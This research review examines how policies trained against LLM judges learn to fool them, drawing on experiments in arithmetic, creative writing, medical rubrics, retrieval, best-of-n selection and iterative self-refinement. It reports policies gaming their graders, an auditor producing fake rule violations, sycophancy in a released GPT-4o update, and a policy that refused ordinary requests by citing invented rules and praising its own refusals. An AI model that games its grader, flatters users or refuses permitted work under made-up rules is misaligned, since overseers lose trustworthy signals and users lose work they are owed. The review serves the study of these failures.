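The judges' acceptance rate rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it, but accuracy never rose detectably. In the worst case, the smallest OLMo judge accepted practically everything the policy wrote, although only 2% of it was correct. The smaller policy made no detectable gain in the control runs with true answers either, but it still solved 32% of the problems at step 150 of those runs. Its fall to 11% or less under three of the judges must therefore come from their verdicts. The larger policy reached 65% with true answers and between 43% and 47% with its three weakest judges.

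Even the Llama judge with 8 billion parameters, 16 times the size of the policy it graded, accepted 28 percentage points more answers by step 150 while the policy's accuracy slipped. In two runs by Lyu and colleagues, the policy also learned to exploit a larger judge, even though that judge had 7 billion parameters, almost five times as many as the policy, and could see the correct answer. However, the experimenters had planted the types of answer that the policy used to exploit it.

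### What tracked the judge

Policies fooled judges less deeply when the judges had a higher AUC. Across the 12 pairings, the rank correlation between AUC and the plateau was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. A rank correlation compares only the order of the pairings, and −1 would mean that a higher AUC always went with a lower plateau. The correlation between the capability gap and the plateau was weaker, at −0.30, and its interval included zero.

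Within each family, the larger judge had the lower plateau. Gao and colleagues likewise found that policies overoptimised less against larger reward models. But across families, size predicted the plateau poorly. With the smaller policy, the plateau was 0.37 for the Qwen judge (7 billion parameters), 0.67 for the Llama judge (8 billion) and 0.85 for the OLMo judge (7 billion). Ranking these three judges by AUC gives the correct order, but their AUCs were all between 0.83 and 0.89, which would not have predicted such large differences in plateau.

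The policies seem to have learned to exploit flaws that were partly specific to their judges. Wang showed the 3-billion-parameter Llama judge wrong answers that had fooled the Qwen judges. Answers that had fooled the weakest Qwen judge rarely fooled the Llama judge, while those that had fooled the two stronger ones sometimes did. The wrong answers looked ordinary. Of 220 that Wang examined, the first error was an incorrect setup of the problem in 127 and an arithmetic slip in 54. Arithmetic slips were no more common under weaker judges.

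Wang also held back three judges (Llama-3.1-8B and the two OLMo models) while looking for measurements that could predict the plateau before training. AUC then ranked all three correctly, while a more elaborate measure that had done better on the earlier pairings ranked one pair in the wrong order. This is only weak support for AUC, because guessing would rank three judges correctly one time in six.

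### Two comparisons against the gap account

Before training any policy against the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, Wang chose two comparisons in which the gap account and the judge account predict different results. On Wang's log-odds measure, the gap was 2.40 when the 3-billion-parameter judge graded the smaller policy and 1.49 when the 7-billion-parameter judge graded the larger one. Under the gap account, the 3-billion-parameter judge should have lasted at least as long as the 7-billion-parameter judge. Instead, its policy reached the 0.3 threshold 2.6 times sooner and the 0.5 threshold 3.5 times sooner, and its plateau was twice as high.

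The smaller policy might have reached the 0.3 onset threshold in fewer steps simply because it changed more per step. To check, Wang measured each policy's KL divergence from its starting point at onset. The smaller policy had moved only 5.0 to 7.3 nats, compared with 13.5 to 15.8 nats for the larger one, although the larger policy's figures come from only two of its four runs.

The other comparison gave the same result. The gap was 1.76 when the 1.5-billion-parameter judge graded the smaller policy and 0.99 when the 3-billion-parameter judge graded the larger one. The pairing with the larger gap reached the 0.3 threshold at step 14, while the other pairing reached it at step 22 or 23.

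These results are evidence against the gap explanation, but they support the judge explanation less directly because the policies differed as well as the judges. The table gives a rough estimate of how much each contributed. Replacing the 3-billion-parameter judge with the 7-billion-parameter one doubled the onset for the larger policy and nearly tripled it for the smaller one, so the judge explains most of the difference in the comparison with gaps of 2.40 and 1.49. In the comparison with gaps of 1.76 and 0.99, the judge explains only about half of the difference, and the policy explains the rest.

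The larger policy generally took longer than the smaller one to fool the same judge, whereas the gap account predicts that a stronger policy would do so sooner (a positive $c$). By the 0.3 threshold, the larger policy took 1.2 times as long with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge, 1.3 times as long with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge and 1.8 times as long with the 3-billion-parameter Llama judge. With the 7-billion-parameter judge it took 0.9 times as long, a difference within the margin of error.

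One possible reason is the effect of difficulty that Lyu and colleagues found, since the same arithmetic problems are harder for the smaller policy. This effect could hide a real effect of the gap between the models. Their results also suggest a cause that neither account includes, which is how often the policy's answers trigger the judge's flaws before training starts.

### Limits of the evidence

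Twelve pairings are too few to distinguish the two explanations statistically. Wang estimates that the plateau correlated more strongly with AUC than with the gap, by 0.38, but the interval for that difference runs from 0.00 to 0.95. For onset, the difference was 0.36, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.91. Even these intervals are too narrow, because they were calculated as if the pairings were independent, although many share a judge or a policy.

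A deeper problem is that there were only two policies. Wang's gap is the log-odds of AUC minus a constant for each policy, so ranking the pairings by gap is the same as ranking them by the log-odds of AUC after adding about 1.2 for every pairing with the smaller policy. Comparing the two explanations therefore tests only whether that one adjustment improves the fit.

One result favoured the gap account. In Wang's main test, which was specified in writing before the runs and used the 0.5 threshold, the larger policy fooled the 7-billion-parameter judge about twice as fast as the smaller policy did. Wang set this result aside because the judge's plateau was only about 0.4, so small fluctuations determined whether a run ever crossed 0.5. Three of the smaller policy's four runs never did. The reason is sound, but Wang gave the 0.3 threshold priority after seeing results. Wang also added some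 of the other analyses, including the 12-pairing correlations, after the runs.

The experiments barely cover the case that matters most, a judge clearly weaker than its policy. Only Qwen3-0.6B was smaller than the policy it graded, and it solved nearly as many of the problems. It also came from a different model generation. The policy fooled it about as quickly and deeply as it fooled the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge, but the plateau for the 1.5-billion-parameter judge was already 0.965, so a weaker judge could hardly have done worse. Wang had stated in advance that this pairing could not decide the question. AUC is also an incomplete measure, since the Llama judge had nearly the same AUC as Qwen3-0.6B on the same policy (0.697 compared with 0.702) but lasted almost twice as long before the policy fooled it.

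These results come from one dataset, one judge prompt and one training recipe without a KL penalty. The judges answered "Yes" or "No" without reasoning first, which probably made them easier to fool. When Wang measured the untrained policies again, they solved 31% and 58% of the problems instead of 33% and 61%. Wang did not find the cause of this measurement error.

The study is a single-author preprint. Wang designed each stage and reports reading all the sampled answers and checking every number. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, working as an AI agent under Wang's direction, wrote the code, ran the experiments, calculated the statistics and wrote the manuscript. Wang recorded a specification before each stage and lists the departures from it, which makes the work easier to scrutinise. But Wang and additional AI agents on the same project carried out the checks Wang describes, so the results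 need independent replication more than most.

### Judge size and policy size in creative writing

A study with larger models gives evidence for both accounts. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to write short stories. Judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters compared pairs of stories, and the policies learned to prefer the winners. Since stories have no correct answer, the gold label was the verdict of a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes, which agreed with the votes on 79% of story pairs it had not seen. The researchers used this model's verdicts to calculate Elo ratings for the policies at each stage of training.

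Some judges gave only a verdict, and others reasoned first. With a 4-billion-parameter policy and verdict-only judges, the policy's rating (averaged over its five best checkpoints) was 1467 with a judge of the same size, 1513 with an 8-billion-parameter judge and 1630 with a 14-billion-parameter judge. Enlarging a judge can therefore help even when the judge is already bigger than the policy. But only $J$ changes here, as with the weakened judge of Kenton and colleagues, so either explanation fits the result, the gap between the models or the judge's own weakness.

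The effect of changing the policy's size depended on the kind of judge. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the two smallest policies reached their best rating near the end of training, at about step 460. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter policy around step 130, after which their ratings fell. We would expect this pattern if the gap between the models were the cause. With a verdict-only judge of the same size, however, the 8-billion-parameter policy kept improving until step 450.

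Swapping the sizes of the two models also had opposite effects for the two kinds of judge. Among verdict-only judges, an 8-billion-parameter policy with a 4-billion-parameter judge was rated 1645, while a 4-billion-parameter policy with an 8-billion-parameter judge was rated 1513. Among reasoning judges, the ratings were 1402 and 1488 respectively. These ratings don't measure hacking directly, since a larger policy may write better stories even if it exploits its judge more. Still, they suggest that the effect of a gap between the models depends on how the judge was trained.

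These results also complicate the explanation that the judge's own weakness is the cause, because the judge that scored best on a fixed test was often not the best one to train with. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often on stories written by people, but the verdict-only judges produced better policies in seven of eight matched comparisons. One partly trained reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a later version with 82.3%. Gupta and Joshi likewise conclude from their survey that a grader's accuracy on a fixed test predicts the direction of training only coarsely. Wang measured AUC on each policy's own answers and used judges with no special training, which may be why AUC was a better predictor in that study.

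Raychev and colleagues ran each configuration once and did not test every combination of sizes. Their gold model was a verdict-only model from the same family as the judges, so it may have favoured policies trained by judges like itself. When a different model compared stories from the two kinds of training, it chose those from verdict-only training about half the time (42 of 80 cases). High ratings also didn't guarantee variety, since 94% of the stories in one highly rated set began with the same line.

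Wang notes that the machine-learning conference ICLR rejected a 2025 version of the study for its 2026 meeting. By itself, the rejection is a weak reason for caution, since ICLR accepted only about 27% of valid submissions. The single runs and the learned gold label are better reasons to treat the results as provisional.

### The experiment that would decide it

A decisive experiment would train four or five policies of different strengths against each of four or five judges, with several runs per pairing. All the models would come from one family, and some judges would be clearly weaker than the policies they graded. The experimenters would measure every model's ability on the same separate set of problems, and every judge's AUC on both a fixed set of answers shared by all judges and each policy's own answers. They would also need control runs with true answers for each policy, and both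 easy and hard training problems, to separate the effect of difficulty from that of the gap between the models.

Wang calls for parts of this, including a smaller judge from the policy's own family, more judge sizes and a harder set of mathematics problems. Such runs take little computing at Wang's scale. A pairing with the smallest policy took 2.5 to 4.4 hours on one A100 graphics processor. But very small models may not be suitable. Wang first chose a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters as the smaller judge, but its AUC of 0.581 was too close to chance to use. The experiment probably needs policies strong enough that a much weaker judge can still grade them better than chance, as in the work by Kenton and colleagues.

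The key test would be to keep the judge fixed and measure when reward hacking begins as the policy gets stronger. It should begin sooner with each stronger policy if the gap is the cause, and at the same point if the judge's own weakness is. The gap might also matter only once the policy is stronger than the judge. Wang's experiment could not have detected that, because the judge was at least as large as the policy in nearly all of its pairings.

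## Does it happen on open-ended tasks and in deployed systems?

Most experiments so far used mathematics or short factual questions, where the experimenters could compare every answer with a known correct one. Developers mainly want judges for tasks with no such answer, like giving health advice or writing an essay. On these tasks, a rising score could mean that the answers are improving or that the policy is fooling the judge. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) notes that researchers usually infer hacking from later evaluations or anecdotes, because they don't know the true reward for any single output.

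Researchers therefore need a substitute for the gold label. People can grade the answers, but this is slow and expensive, and they make mistakes. Grading with a stronger model is cheaper, but the policy may fool that model too. Researchers can also plant a known flaw in the judge and count how often the policy exploits it. This measures hacking clearly but doesn't show how often policies would find a judge's natural flaws.

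### A policy that fooled the gold judge too

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) at Meta and Yale used a stronger model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, as the gold label. It scored answers to a wide range of requests on a scale from 0 to 9. The researchers then trained smaller judges, Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to reproduce those scores. The verdict-only judges learned to give just a score. The reasoning judges, which had at most 8 billion parameters, also learned to imitate the reasoning that gpt-oss-120b had written before each score.

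Liu and colleagues trained three policies, with 4, 7 and 8 billion parameters, against these judges for up to 1,200 steps of GRPO. The reward was the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each, so a 60% probability of a 7 and a 40% probability of an 8 would give a reward of 7.4. During training, gpt-oss-120b also scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new requests.

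With verdict-only judges, the results resembled the overoptimisation curves of Gao and colleagues. Most policies eventually received the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, while their scores from the gold judge peaked and then fell. With larger judges, the gold scores generally peaked higher and fell later. But even the 14-billion-parameter judge, larger than any of the policies, did not prevent hacking, and neither did a KL penalty.

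The reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters seemed to solve the problem. The policies' scores from the gold judge rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. (With a 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge, they still declined, though less severely than with a verdict-only judge of the same size.)

But when Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that the 8-billion-parameter policy had learned to refuse requests, cite an invented rule that prohibited them, and praise its own refusals. It did this consistently in more than 100 answers they inspected. When one user asked for a short essay on habits that lead to success, the policy wrote no essay, and the gold judge gave the answer a 9. The judge's instructions already included protections against manipulative answers, and Liu and colleagues rewrote them several times but could not get the judge to catch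 this strategy.

The strategy also worked on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark in which a language model, here GPT-4.1, compares a model's answers with those of a baseline. The policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, above Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and just below OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts, but another version, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, reached 86.2% on them using a similar strategy. The 4- and 7-billion-parameter policies did worse on the benchmark, which Liu and colleagues attribute to differences between the starting models.

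An 8-billion-parameter policy therefore misled both gpt-oss-120b, which has about 15 times as many parameters, and GPT-4.1, without training on the verdicts of either. However, the policy had an advantage against gpt-oss-120b because its training judge had learned to imitate that model.

A judge's agreement with the gold judge before policy training did not predict what would happen. The table gives agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

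| Training judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Policies' scores from the gold judge |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict-only, 14B | 87.8 | Peaked, then fell |
| Verdict-only, 14B, with rubrics written by the gold judge | 89.7 | Similar signs of hacking |
| Reasoning, 8B, trained without the gold judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Similar signs of hacking |
| Reasoning, 4B, trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
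| Reasoning, 8B, trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |

Unlike the other judges, the last two had learned from the gold judge's reasoning. Liu and colleagues conclude that such detailed supervision may be critical for training a good judge. A less favourable explanation is that a judge that learns to reason like the gold judge also picks up its blind spots, so the same tricks fool both. The refusals suggest that this was at least part of the reason.

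Raychev and colleagues had found the opposite with story writing, but their gold model gave only a verdict, while gpt-oss-120b reasons before it scores. In both experiments, the judges that seemed best worked like the gold model. Two studies can't establish a general rule, but both results could partly reflect flaws that the judge and the gold model shared.

### Weak and strong graders for medical and science questions

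A policy that fools one reference model may not fool several. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI (2026) used a panel of three: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy to answer medical and science questions. A judge decided which of a rubric's criteria each answer met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met.

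On the untrained policy's answers, the weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the majority of the panel on 83% of the medical criteria and 76% of the science criteria. The stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b, agreed with the panel on 92% in both fields. "Weaker" here means weaker than gpt-oss-120b, not necessarily weaker than the policy.

Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria for which the policy had newly gained credit. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of those credits that all three panel members rejected:

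$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of new credits that the whole panel rejects}}{\text{weight of all new credits}}.$$

| Judge used in training | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

As with the judge-truth gap, the increase is more informative than the level, because an unreliable judge sometimes changes its verdict between checkpoints even when the answer has not improved.

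The difference also appeared on HealthBench, a separate benchmark of health questions. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The policy trained with gpt-oss-120b was still improving at the last checkpoint, where it scored 0.316.

Mahmoud and colleagues also repeated the medical run, again with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, using policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. For all three policy sizes, the exploitation rate started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. This resembles the test proposed at the end of the previous section. The gap account predicts a larger rise for larger policies, so the result favours the judge account. However, it covers only one judge and one subject, and the exploitation rate measures how much of the new credit was false, not how soon hacking began.

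The judges mistakenly gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied something it should have stated, or covered the right topic without making the required claim. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as gpt-oss-120b, but the mix of the three types was nearly the same for both judges and hardly changed during training.

### Planting a single flaw

An ordinary judge has many flaws at once, which makes it hard to tell why a policy exploits one and not another. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026; a different group from the Wang who ran the arithmetic experiments) therefore planted one flaw at a time. One judge scored each answer against a rubric. A second judge checked only for a particular feature, such as self-praise, and added a bonus of 0.5 if it found it.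 The rubric score was the gold label, and the rubric score plus any bonus was the reward, so hacking appeared as a widening gap between the two.

The policy had 4 billion parameters and both judges had 27 billion, so this experiment shows how policies respond to a flaw in a judge, but not whether weaker judges have more flaws. Wang and colleagues tried four features on each of two datasets, one of general instructions and one of health questions. The policy learned to exploit the flaw in six of the eight runs. They suspect that in the other two, the rewarded feature was too rare for the policy to discover in time. This fits Lyu and colleagues' finding that a policy first exploits flaws its answers already trigger.

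The timing also depended on whether the feature tended to appear in good answers. Wang and colleagues measured this over the first 60 steps with an odds ratio. If 20% of successful answers and 10% of unsuccessful ones contain the feature, the ratio is

$$\frac{0.2/0.8}{0.1/0.9} = 2.25.$$

A ratio above 1 means the feature is more common in successful answers. The table shows the runs on general instructions. The last column gives the trained policy's score on an instruction-following benchmark, where the untrained model scored 31.7 and a model trained without the planted flaw scored 33.3.

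| Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| A certain layout | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |
| Phrases of blessing | Not reported | No hacking | Not reported |

On health questions, hacking began at steps 68, 91 and 460, again in order of the odds ratio. Wang and colleagues suggest that a feature common in good answers spreads because training reinforces those answers anyway. This adds a second mechanism to the account by Lyu and colleagues, whose planted answers contained no real work and so could spread only by fooling the judge. With six runs, though, the relationship between the odds ratio and when hacking begins is only suggestive.

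Self-praise took longest to emerge on general instructions, but it did the most damage on both datasets. On HealthBench, the policy scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a planted flaw, and 36.1 after learning to praise itself. The general benchmark Arena-Hard did not always reveal the damage. On it, the policy that learned self-praise on general instructions scored 10.5, while the policy trained without a flaw scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the language model that grades the benchmark also rewards self-praise.

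### When the grader is right but the answers get worse

Even a judge that grades every criterion correctly can make a policy worse if the criteria leave something out. Mahmoud and colleagues found that strong models preferred the trained policy's answers when grading with the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers when judging overall quality without it. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Every criterion in these datasets had a positive weight, so a longer answer could earn more credit, and a false claim might not lower the score if no criterion covered it.

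*Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) describes a similar problem in retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers questions using passages found by a search. Some developers reward the model for the share of its sentences that a checker finds supported by the passages. Models trained this way learn to copy sentences from the passages, because that is the easiest way to write a supported sentence.

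Blocking the copying did not solve this. With a KL penalty, the policy copied no more than before training, but it refused more than twice as many questions, and its other answers became shorter and less informative. With a penalty for copying, it declined to answer most questions. All the standard training methods tested raised the reward, but two language models that compared whole answers preferred none of the resulting policies to the untrained one.

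This is reward hacking but not judge hacking as defined earlier, because the checker is correct that a copied sentence is supported. A more capable checker would accept it too. So before blaming a weak judge for poor answers, a developer should check whether the judge made mistakes or correctly applied a poor standard.

### Hacking that researchers found by accident

Researchers have sometimes run into judge hacking while working on something else. *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026), a researcher's blog post, describes a 4-billion-parameter policy trained to answer questions with GPT-4o as its judge. At around step 400, its judged accuracy on a separate set of factual questions jumped from about 5% to about 95%. But only 6.7% of the responses marked correct, or about 6% of all responses, contained the reference answer, so the policy was hardly more accurate than before. It had learned a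 style of formatting that GPT-4o rewarded. Three other models and every other mix of rewards in the project showed nothing unusual, so a training setup that works for one model may fail abruptly for another.

*PROBE* (2026) trained a policy to act as an auditor that tests whether AI agents follow their rules. One rule prohibited agents from making changes without confirmation. As training went on, a language-model judge reported more violations of this rule, rising from 133 to 302. A program that checked the agents' actions confirmed none of them, and two of the researchers, who labelled a sample by hand, found that none of the judge's reports about this rule was correct. The auditor had apparently learned to produce conversations that looked like violations to the judge. Someone who saw only the judge's reports would have thought the auditor was getting much better at finding dangerous behaviour.

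*MEMENTO* (2026), a study of agents that read long documents, reports frequent hacking of its judge, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, in early experiments. The researchers then screened answers for hedging, ambiguity, excessive length and special symbols before grading them. They also used a much larger Qwen3 model for the final evaluation, so that answers written to please the training judge would not inflate their results. This is useful evidence that the problem arises in ordinary research, but the paper gives no figures for how often or how badly the agents fooled the judge.

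### When the weaker judge is a person

People are also imperfect judges, especially of long arguments and computer programs. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that, in question answering and programming, optimising an imperfect reward taught models to persuade human evaluators even when the models' answers were wrong. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is the method that RLAIF adapts by replacing people's judgements with a model's.

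To test whether the reward was responsible, the researchers also trained models that earned reward only if an answer was correct or a program passed all its tests. These models became more accurate, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. In question answering, they learned to give the right answer without a convincing explanation, so evaluators often marked themselves as unsure.

The comparison shows that a model trained for approval may convince people of wrong answers, while one trained for correctness may fail to convince them of right ones. A person or weak language model that can't check an answer independently has to rely partly on how the answer is presented.

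### Models released to the public

The best-known failure of this kind in a released product also involved human feedback. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, that made it too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI reported in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

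OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment, quoted by the software developer Willison (2025), was that this and several other changes had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem in combination. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes a further explanation, that the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

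The new signal came from users, not a weaker language model, so the episode is closer to the human experiments above than to RLAIF. It shows that a reward based on approval can damage a widely used product, but OpenAI made several changes at once, and its account doesn't show how much of the damage the ratings caused.

A later case was less harmful but better documented. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures far too often. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, available at the time, produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". In 76.2% of the training datasets OpenAI examined, the reward meant to encourage this personality was higher for answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins than for answers to the same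 tasks that didn't.

OpenAI applied the reward only when training with the Nerdy instructions, but creature words became more common without those instructions too, by nearly the same proportion. Some of the model's own answers also went back into its training data, which reinforced the habit. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026 and removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, and it had the same habit. OpenAI's account doesn't identify what computed the reward, so it's unclear whether the grader was a weaker model.

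OpenAI's accounts of these two episodes don't document a released model that became worse because a weaker language model had graded it. Users could notice such a model's bad habit, as they did with the flattery and the goblins, but only the developer could trace it to a particular reward and identify the model that supplied it.

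## Does it happen when no model weights are trained?

Selecting answers by a judge's scores, or revising an answer or a prompt in response to those scores, leaves the model's weights unchanged. Like training, though, these methods favor whatever the judge scores highly, including wrong answers whose errors it misses. Revision also carries the resulting text into the next round, which can build on it.

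### Choosing the best of many answers

Suppose the earlier policy gets 40% of its answers right, and the judge accepts 95% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. The system samples $n$ answers and returns a random one of those the judge accepts, or any answer if it rejects them all. The chance of returning an accepted wrong answer is 18% with one sample, 26% with two, and 31% with four. It levels off at about 32%, the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Selection still helps, raising accuracy from 40% with one sample to about 68% with many.

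Graded scores can do more damage, because the top score may belong to a rare kind of wrong answer. Suppose that 40% of the model's answers are correct and score 0.90, 58% are plainly wrong and score 0.30, and 2% are wrong but so convincing that they score 0.99. The system returns a convincing wrong answer whenever at least one turns up among the $n$ samples, which happens with probability

$$1 - 0.98^n.$$

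It returns a correct answer if at least one sample is correct and none is of the convincing kind. This happens with probability $0.98^n - 0.58^n$.

| Samples | Returns a convincing wrong answer | Returns a correct answer | Average score of the returned answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 40% | 0.55 |
| 4 | 8% | 81% | 0.84 |
| 6 | 11% | 85% | 0.89 |
| 16 | 28% | 72% | 0.92 |
| 64 | 73% | 27% | 0.97 |
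| 256 | 99% | 1% | 0.99 |

Accuracy peaks at six samples. With 64 samples, accuracy is lower than with no selection, even though the judge's score keeps rising, as in the overoptimisation curves of Gao and colleagues. An ordinary test of the judge would give little warning of this decline, because the judge's AUC is 0.97.

*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) finds a similar contrast in a simple mathematical model. More samples reliably help when the scoring model suits the task, but when it is badly wrong, quality peaks at some number of samples and then falls. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that, in models that control robots, choosing from more candidates increasingly favours those with over-optimistic scores. Besides a rise followed by a fall, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) allows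 for quality that keeps rising, falls from the start, or falls and then recovers, according to Wahi's summary.

A judge can also look reliable overall but be useless for selection, which depends only on how it ranks answers to the same question. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives an example with four candidate answers, the best of which has a quality of 0.90. If the judge gives all four the same top score, the system picks at random and gets an average quality of 0.74. The judge's scores may still correlate well with quality across a whole dataset, because it tends to score answers to easy questions higher than answers to hard ones.

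Picking one answer out of many is also harder than comparing two. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested judges of AI research agents and found them less accurate when they had to pick the sound work out of a set with four to seven flawed alternatives than when they judged single pairs. Some of that drop is expected, because a judge that prefers the sound work in 90% of pairs would rank it above all of six alternatives only 53% of the time if its errors were independent.

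Selection can still work well at the sample sizes that developers use. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), a judge picked the best of several answers to open-ended questions, and a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded the picks. The average gain over a single answer rose from 7.8 points with four samples to 17.2 points with 40, with no sign of a peak. One of the two judges, GPT-OSS-20B, belongs to the same family as the grader, so the two may miss some of the same flaws. GPT-OSS-120B can also give top marks to bad answers, such as the refusals that Liu and colleagues found. But those came from a policy trained for hundreds of steps, and a model that hasn't trained against a judge probably writes such answers very rarely.

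### One model as author and judge

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) showed the first clear case of reward hacking through revision alone. One model, GPT-3.5 in some runs and GPT-4 in others, was both author and judge under different instructions, so the two were equally capable.

The experiment began with 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. In each of five rounds, the judge gave written feedback and scored the essay from 1 to 10 on grammar and punctuation, depth, detail and style, and then overall. The author used the feedback to rewrite the essay. The researchers varied whether each role could see one or three earlier rounds. This gave four combinations, so each model produced 92 sequences of essays.

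Pan and colleagues hired 23 people to provide the gold label. All were native English speakers with a humanities degree or a job teaching humanities. Three of them graded each version of an essay, using the same rubric as the judge. No grader saw two versions from the same sequence, so none could reward an essay merely for having changed.

The GPT-3.5 judge roughly agreed with the human graders about the original essays but scored the rewritten ones much higher than the humans did. In the last round, the human scores fell while the judge's stayed high. Grammar and punctuation was the only category in which both scores kept rising. In the other categories, the human scores stopped rising after the first rewrite or fell in the later rounds.

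Pan and colleagues also had a fresh copy of GPT-3.5 grade each essay without seeing the earlier conversation, and its scores stayed close to the human ones. With the same weights, the model inflated grades inside the loop but not outside it, so a lack of ability can't explain the inflation.

The judge's scores seem to have drifted from the human scores because the author and judge shared conversation history. The gap appeared when both saw the same number of earlier rounds, and it was larger with three rounds than with one. When they saw different numbers of rounds, the gap was not statistically significant, even though one of them saw more rounds than either did in the one-round setting. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads both roles to misread the rubric in the same way.

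GPT-4's scores were also too high, but the human scores rose in the later rounds as well, so the drift was milder. The author and judge were equally capable in both cases, so a gap between them can't explain why there was less hacking with GPT-4, whereas the judge's own weakness could. This is only weak evidence that the judge's weakness is the cause, because the comparison covers just two models and GPT-4 may have been better at improving essays. Pan and colleagues never paired a strong author with a weaker judge.

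A different group, whose first author was also named Pan, had described a related failure in February 2024. According to the later Pan paper, a model repeatedly revised tweets to make them more engaging, and the tweets also became more toxic. The experiment used simulated readers. Even a perfect judge of engagement would not have prevented the failure, because the goal left out toxicity.

### Newer models and scientific papers

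In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 rewrote scientific papers to get better scores from AI reviewers. The researchers tested both models with four prompts and three reviewers (GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5), for 24 combinations. Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a 1-to-10 scale, and each reviewer raised more scores than it lowered. To check that the papers had not simply improved, the researchers compared the wording of 60 rewritten papers with the originals.

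These pairings included a newer model writing for an older reviewer and a model writing for itself. GPT-5.4 was the more effective rewriter with every reviewer, including a copy of itself. The prompts gave the rewriters no examples, so current models seem able to tailor text somewhat to AI reviewers' preferences before any feedback loop begins.

This makes it harder to interpret good results from loops that do use feedback. *AppliedScientist* (2026) describes a system that revised 30 papers over five rounds in response to an AI reviewer. The average score rose from 5.37 for the originals to 6.53 for the best revision of each paper. The gains were much larger with the reviewer's feedback than when the system revised papers on its own. A second AI reviewer, whose comments the system never saw, also gave rising scores, and the researchers conclude that the papers really improved.

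They may be right, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Taking the best-scoring of several revisions overstates the gain, because a revision can score highest partly because the reviewer overrated it. The second reviewer rules out tricks that work on only one reviewer, but not tricks that work on AI reviewers in general, and the rewritten papers had raised scores from all three models that reviewed them. Human reviewers settled whether the essays had improved, and only they could do the same for the papers.

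### Tricks stored in a prompt

Prompt optimisation can produce such tricks too. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) describes using automatic prompt optimisation at work for several months, mostly for checking contracts and legal compliance. One model rewrote the instructions for an agent, the agent attempted a set of test cases, and the system kept the new instructions if the score did not fall.

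In one case, a judge compared the agent's explanation of a problem in a contract with a human reviewer's explanation. The optimising model changed the instructions so that every explanation began with fixed wording full of terms the judge favoured. Even with the reviewer's explanation for comparison, the judge passed 80.0% of the agent's explanations, up from 23.1%, while the agent became no better at finding problems.

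The agents and judges came from two capability levels of one model family released in 2026, so the judge and agent were at most one level apart. Wahi reports single runs, and most of the test sets had fewer than 20 cases. But repeating a run usually changed the result by at most one case, which is far too little to explain a rise of 57 percentage points.

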